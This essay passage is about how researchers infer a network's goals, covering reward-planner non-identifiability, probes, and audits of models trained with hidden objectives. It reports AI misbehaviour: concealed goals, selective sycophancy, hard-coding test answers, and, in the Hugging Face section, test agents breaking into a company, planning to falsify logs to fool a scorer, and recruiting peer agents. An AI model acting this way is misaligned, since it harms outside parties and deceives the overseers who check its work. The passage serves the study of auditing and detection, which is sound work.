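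A 1981 argument by the philosopher John McDowell comes closer to requiring shared goals. He doubted that an outsider could master a community's word for something it admires, such as courage, from neutral descriptions of the acts the word covers. Those acts may have nothing obvious in common apart from what the community sees in them, so the outsider wouldn't know how to apply the word to a new case. But McDowell asked only that the outsider try to understand why the community admires them, which the outsider can do without sharing the admiration.

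The positions that illustrate one of AlphaZero's concepts can look unrelated, even to experts, until they see what White gains. Someone who knew how the pieces move but not that the aim is checkmate might see no concept in them.

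## Finding out what goals a network has

AlphaZero's goal is easy to state, because its designers rewarded it for winning at chess. It is harder to be sure what a language model is trying to do, if anything, because training may have taught it to pursue something its developers never intended. An interpreter has to infer such a goal from the network's behaviour or its internals. Behaviour alone is compatible with any goal, unless the interpreter assumes something about how well the network pursues its goal.

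### One policy, three goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by dividing an agent into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. The planner *p* is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy π, which lists what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and mistakes. A pair of planner and reward function fits the agent if *p*(*R*) = π.

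Suppose a machine can press button A or button B, and it always presses A. At least three pairs fit:

| What the machine wants | Reward for A | Reward for B | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Not A | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Presses A whatever the rewards are |

The first machine is rational, the second is as irrational as possible, and the third has no goal and follows a fixed rule. They behave identically, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to help or improve one of them. If engineers repaired the planner so that it always took the best action for its goal, the first machine would still press A and the second would switch to B.

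More observation doesn't help identify the goal. The animal that went to the food in all 20 trials might know where the food is, hate food, and reliably choose the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, which leaves no further behaviour to observe. Even then, any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

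Preferring the simplest description does little to rule out the second and third, which most people would call contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for some policy has a million bits, and that applying a planner to a reward function to get the policy takes another 100 bits. Any pair that fits the policy must then need at least 999,900 bits. But "follow this policy and want nothing" might need only 1,000,100 bits, which is within 200 bits of the simplest possible description. The same is true of a description whose reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.

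Negating both the true planner and the true reward function also gives a pair that fits the behavior, has the opposite goal, and is about as simple as the true pair. These results depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, because someone could design a language with a one-letter name for the true pair, but they hold for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

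The proof shows that simplicity doesn't exclude the wrong answers. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that simplicity would also count against the right answer, because human irrationality is full of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of what these people want would have to specify the size of each mistake. The paper is about people, but the mathematics applies equally to a network's policy.

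### Assumptions, and a look inside

People constantly judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. One candidate is the assumption that agents make random mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. This rules out the machine that always chooses the worst button, but it can mislead when mistakes are systematic. If someone wants to stop smoking but smokes 20 cigarettes a day, an interpreter who assumes random mistakes will conclude that the person wants to smoke, and will grow more confident of this with each cigarette.

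The interpreter can also look at how the agent reaches its choices. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob could hold any of 990 pairs from the 45 cards she can't see, and only one pair would beat her, so the odds are heavily in her favour. But Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and be trusting the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning pair.

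Two short programs would both make her call:

| | How it estimates Alice's chance of winning | When it calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | From the cards | If the chance is above one half |
| Alice wants to lose to Bob | From Bob's behaviour | If the chance is below one half |

Someone who can read the program can tell which Alice is playing, even though her move is the same. The goal also explains what the steps alone do not, such as why the second program folds when Bob looks nervous.

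But this relies on labels like "chance of winning", which a trained network doesn't have. Without them, we can see only that the second program computes a number that falls when Bob looks confident, and that it calls when the number is low. The number might be Alice's chance of winning, in which case she is trying to lose. Or it might be her chance of losing, which falls because she thinks Bob looks confident only when he is bluffing. In that case, she is trying to win.

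Armstrong suggests looking at how the number connects with everything else. If it rises when Alice's own cards are better, and also after Bob turns out to have had a poor hand in a similar situation, it is probably an estimate of her chance of winning. A harder case comes from Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to a word on the table. Bob says "aquatic" to indicate "dolphin", but Alice picks "New York", which is on the coast. Her model of how Bob associates words is bad and gets worse with every round. She might be trying to lose, or she might be trying to understand Bob and failing. The second explanation is more plausible if the same part of her program is active whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him.

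The theorem doesn't cover evidence of this kind, because it considers only the policy. Such evidence can still be ambiguous, since several accounts of a network's mechanism can pass the same tests.

### Keeping a log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers calls the general project propositional interpretability. It aims to find a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. He proposes a "thought log" that would record these attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A better log would also include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

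The log has to be limited to attitudes that are active or important, because a system that believes it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or Paris is in France, and so on without end. The log also needs information about the system's surroundings if, as many philosophers think, what a state represents depends partly on what the system is connected to. But researchers have an advantage over Lewis's imaginary interpreter, because they can actually record every weight and activation.

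Current methods are better at finding beliefs than goals. For example, researchers trained probes on a network that played the board game Othello, and could read from its activations which squares held black pieces. They could do this because they knew where the pieces were and could train the probes on the correct answers. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would already need to know the network's goals.

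Other methods have different problems. One feature in a language model was active when the model was being sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that this doesn't show that the model had sycophancy as a goal, or even had the concept. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" may include a goal in plain English, but it is often incomplete or wrong about why the model gave its answer.

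Chalmers describes two principles for working out what a state represents, one based on what causes the state and the other on what the state causes. The second matters more for goals, because a goal is often something that hasn't happened yet. On one version of this principle, a system wants an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. The interpreter therefore needs to know the system's beliefs to work out its desires. Chalmers also thinks that acting on one's beliefs to get what one wants is plausibly part of what it means to have beliefs and desires.

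This brings back a modest form of charity, because the interpreter has to assume that the system generally acts sensibly given what it believes. That assumption rules out the second machine, because we wouldn't say that something wants to avoid A if it knowingly and reliably brings A about. It doesn't distinguish the first machine from the third, which has no goal.

A mechanistic account may predict a system's actions better than the log does. Chalmers replies that such an account doesn't explain why the system acted and can miss what different actions have in common, which was also Dennett's point about the Martians and the stockbroker.

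### Auditing a model with a concealed goal

Researchers can test whether these methods find goals by giving a network a goal and asking other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to produce whatever it believed would get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The model had learned from invented documents about supposed flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

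Four teams tried to find a model's goal without being told it, and three succeeded. The successful teams could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data. The comparison can't show how much access to the internals helped, because the team that lacked the data also lacked the internals.

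The goal explained why one model had so many behaviours that otherwise had nothing in common. An investigator could notice the chocolate and a dozen other oddities, and even find the activations responsible for each, without seeing what connected them. Knowing the goal also helped to predict new behaviour, since the model exploited some flaws that the documents described but that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

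A contest like this is hard to repeat, because the teams know the answer afterwards. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each was a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or trying to make users emotionally attached. The researchers trained some versions on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it, then trained all of them to avoid admitting to it.

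The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An investigation succeeded if another language model judged any of its ten guesses to be right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus making the model write a user's messages | 53.2% |
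| Conversation, plus making the model continue many pieces of text | 58.0% |

In the last two rows, a second model helped by writing varied prompts. Tools that read or changed the activations helped with some of the easier models, but with the hardest ones they did slightly worse on average than conversation alone. Trying to make models more honest led some to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

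One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent made the model write a user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then asked for feedback while posing as an employee of different companies, and discovered the pattern. The pattern explained why the model might praise a piece of work in one conversation and criticise it in another. But it is a rule about behaviour, and the model may or may not have a goal of pleasing Anthropic. Many of the 14 behaviours are like this, so an agent can succeed on the benchmark without finding a goal.

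Good evidence about the mechanism was sometimes not enough to identify a network's goal. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found directly relevant active features, concerning the input and output formats of programming problems. But as with the microprocessor, a hypothesis was missing. The investigating agent asked general questions about coding and never considered that the model might be cheating.

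Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by short, narrow training may leave clearer traces than ones that develop gradually. Their investigator also had the advantage of knowing there was something to find.

Another approach is to examine what training rewarded. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) presents a program that proposes an objective in plain language, checks how much of the reward it explains, and then looks for another to explain the rest. In tests, the resulting lists recovered over 90% of the reward's behaviour, though the method relies on language models as judges. It can reveal that developers are rewarding something they didn't intend, but it can't establish which goal the network learned, because different goals can earn the same reward. For example, a model rewarded for pleasing answers might learn to be helpful or to flatter.

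### Fitting preferences to choices

Economists often infer what people value from the choices they make. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this with language models. They repeatedly asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred, and gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P* = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²)),

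where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both have σ² = 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better, which Mazeika and colleagues took as evidence that coherent values emerge as models grow. They also reported disturbing preferences, such as valuing people's lives differently depending on their country.

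A good fit is informative because it describes many choices with few numbers. There are 124,750 possible pairs among 500 outcomes, but the formula needs only 500 averages and 500 spreads, and it can predict the model's choice between pairs that were never tested. It also explains why a model that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* will probably prefer *x* to *z*, which a record of its activations on the first two questions would not explain.

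But the fit can't show that the model is pursuing these values. The formula assumes a planner that tends to choose the more valuable outcome. If we reversed the sign of every average and assumed a planner that tends to choose the less valuable outcome, we would get the same probabilities. We can easily dismiss this reversal with a modest assumption of rationality, but it is harder to rule out that the model has no goal and is reproducing patterns from its training text.

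Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the preferences language models express are very unstable when the format of the question changes. Forced choices can also create the appearance of a preference. If a model must choose between saving a person in France and one in Peru, and can't answer that the two matter equally, a slight bias towards one country's name will look like a difference in how it values the two people's lives. A stronger test would check whether the model acts on the same preferences during a task, when nobody has asked about them.

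### What OpenAI's agents were after

Investigators sometimes have to look for a motive that nobody planted. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked, although stealing the answers was an obvious explanation. Two of the three investigators were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was from Redwood Research.

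The first evidence is that the agents hardly needed the answers. In each problem, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of data, called a flag. Some problems were impossible by mistake. Within hours of starting to share messages, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any problem. They kept working because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained without exploiting the flaw. Many were also already confident their own problem was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a genuine solution.

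The agents' messages fit this explanation. By 10 July, the day before the attack began in earnest, most of the messages were about how to deceive the scorer. The agents hoped that Hugging Face's private data would include records of other runs of the test, which might show how the scorer judged them. Their activity there fell sharply after they found nothing useful, though many of their runs also ended at about that time.

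The agents' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Many were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, and in every case the investigators saw, the stated reason was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. They showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, although anyone with the full record could read it.

In fact, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. A list of the commands they ran explains how they got into Hugging Face, but not why they kept looking after they had the answers. To explain that, we need both their goal and their false belief about the scorer, as Chalmers's account would lead us to expect.

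It is less clear what the agents wanted beyond this. An agent that only wanted to pass its own test should have avoided experiments that might ruin its chances, but some agents took part in such experiments to get information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose because it had already seen its flag. That fits a goal of passing one's own test fairly well, since agents with no hope of passing had nothing to protect. But Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help "peers", and the experiments fit that too.

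The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the enormous volume of records. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they didn't notice it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. The agents' messages and actions are better evidence than their stated reasoning alone because they show where the agents put their effort, but the investigators depended on the same model to sort many of them.

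They also couldn't run experiments on the main model involved, an internal one they had no access to. A useful experiment would have been to tell new agents truthfully that the scorer checked only the flag. If those agents had then submitted their flags and lost interest in Hugging Face, the case for this motive would be much stronger. Even that wouldn't show how the agents came to have the goal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for investigations that also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, but that question was outside the scope of this investigation.
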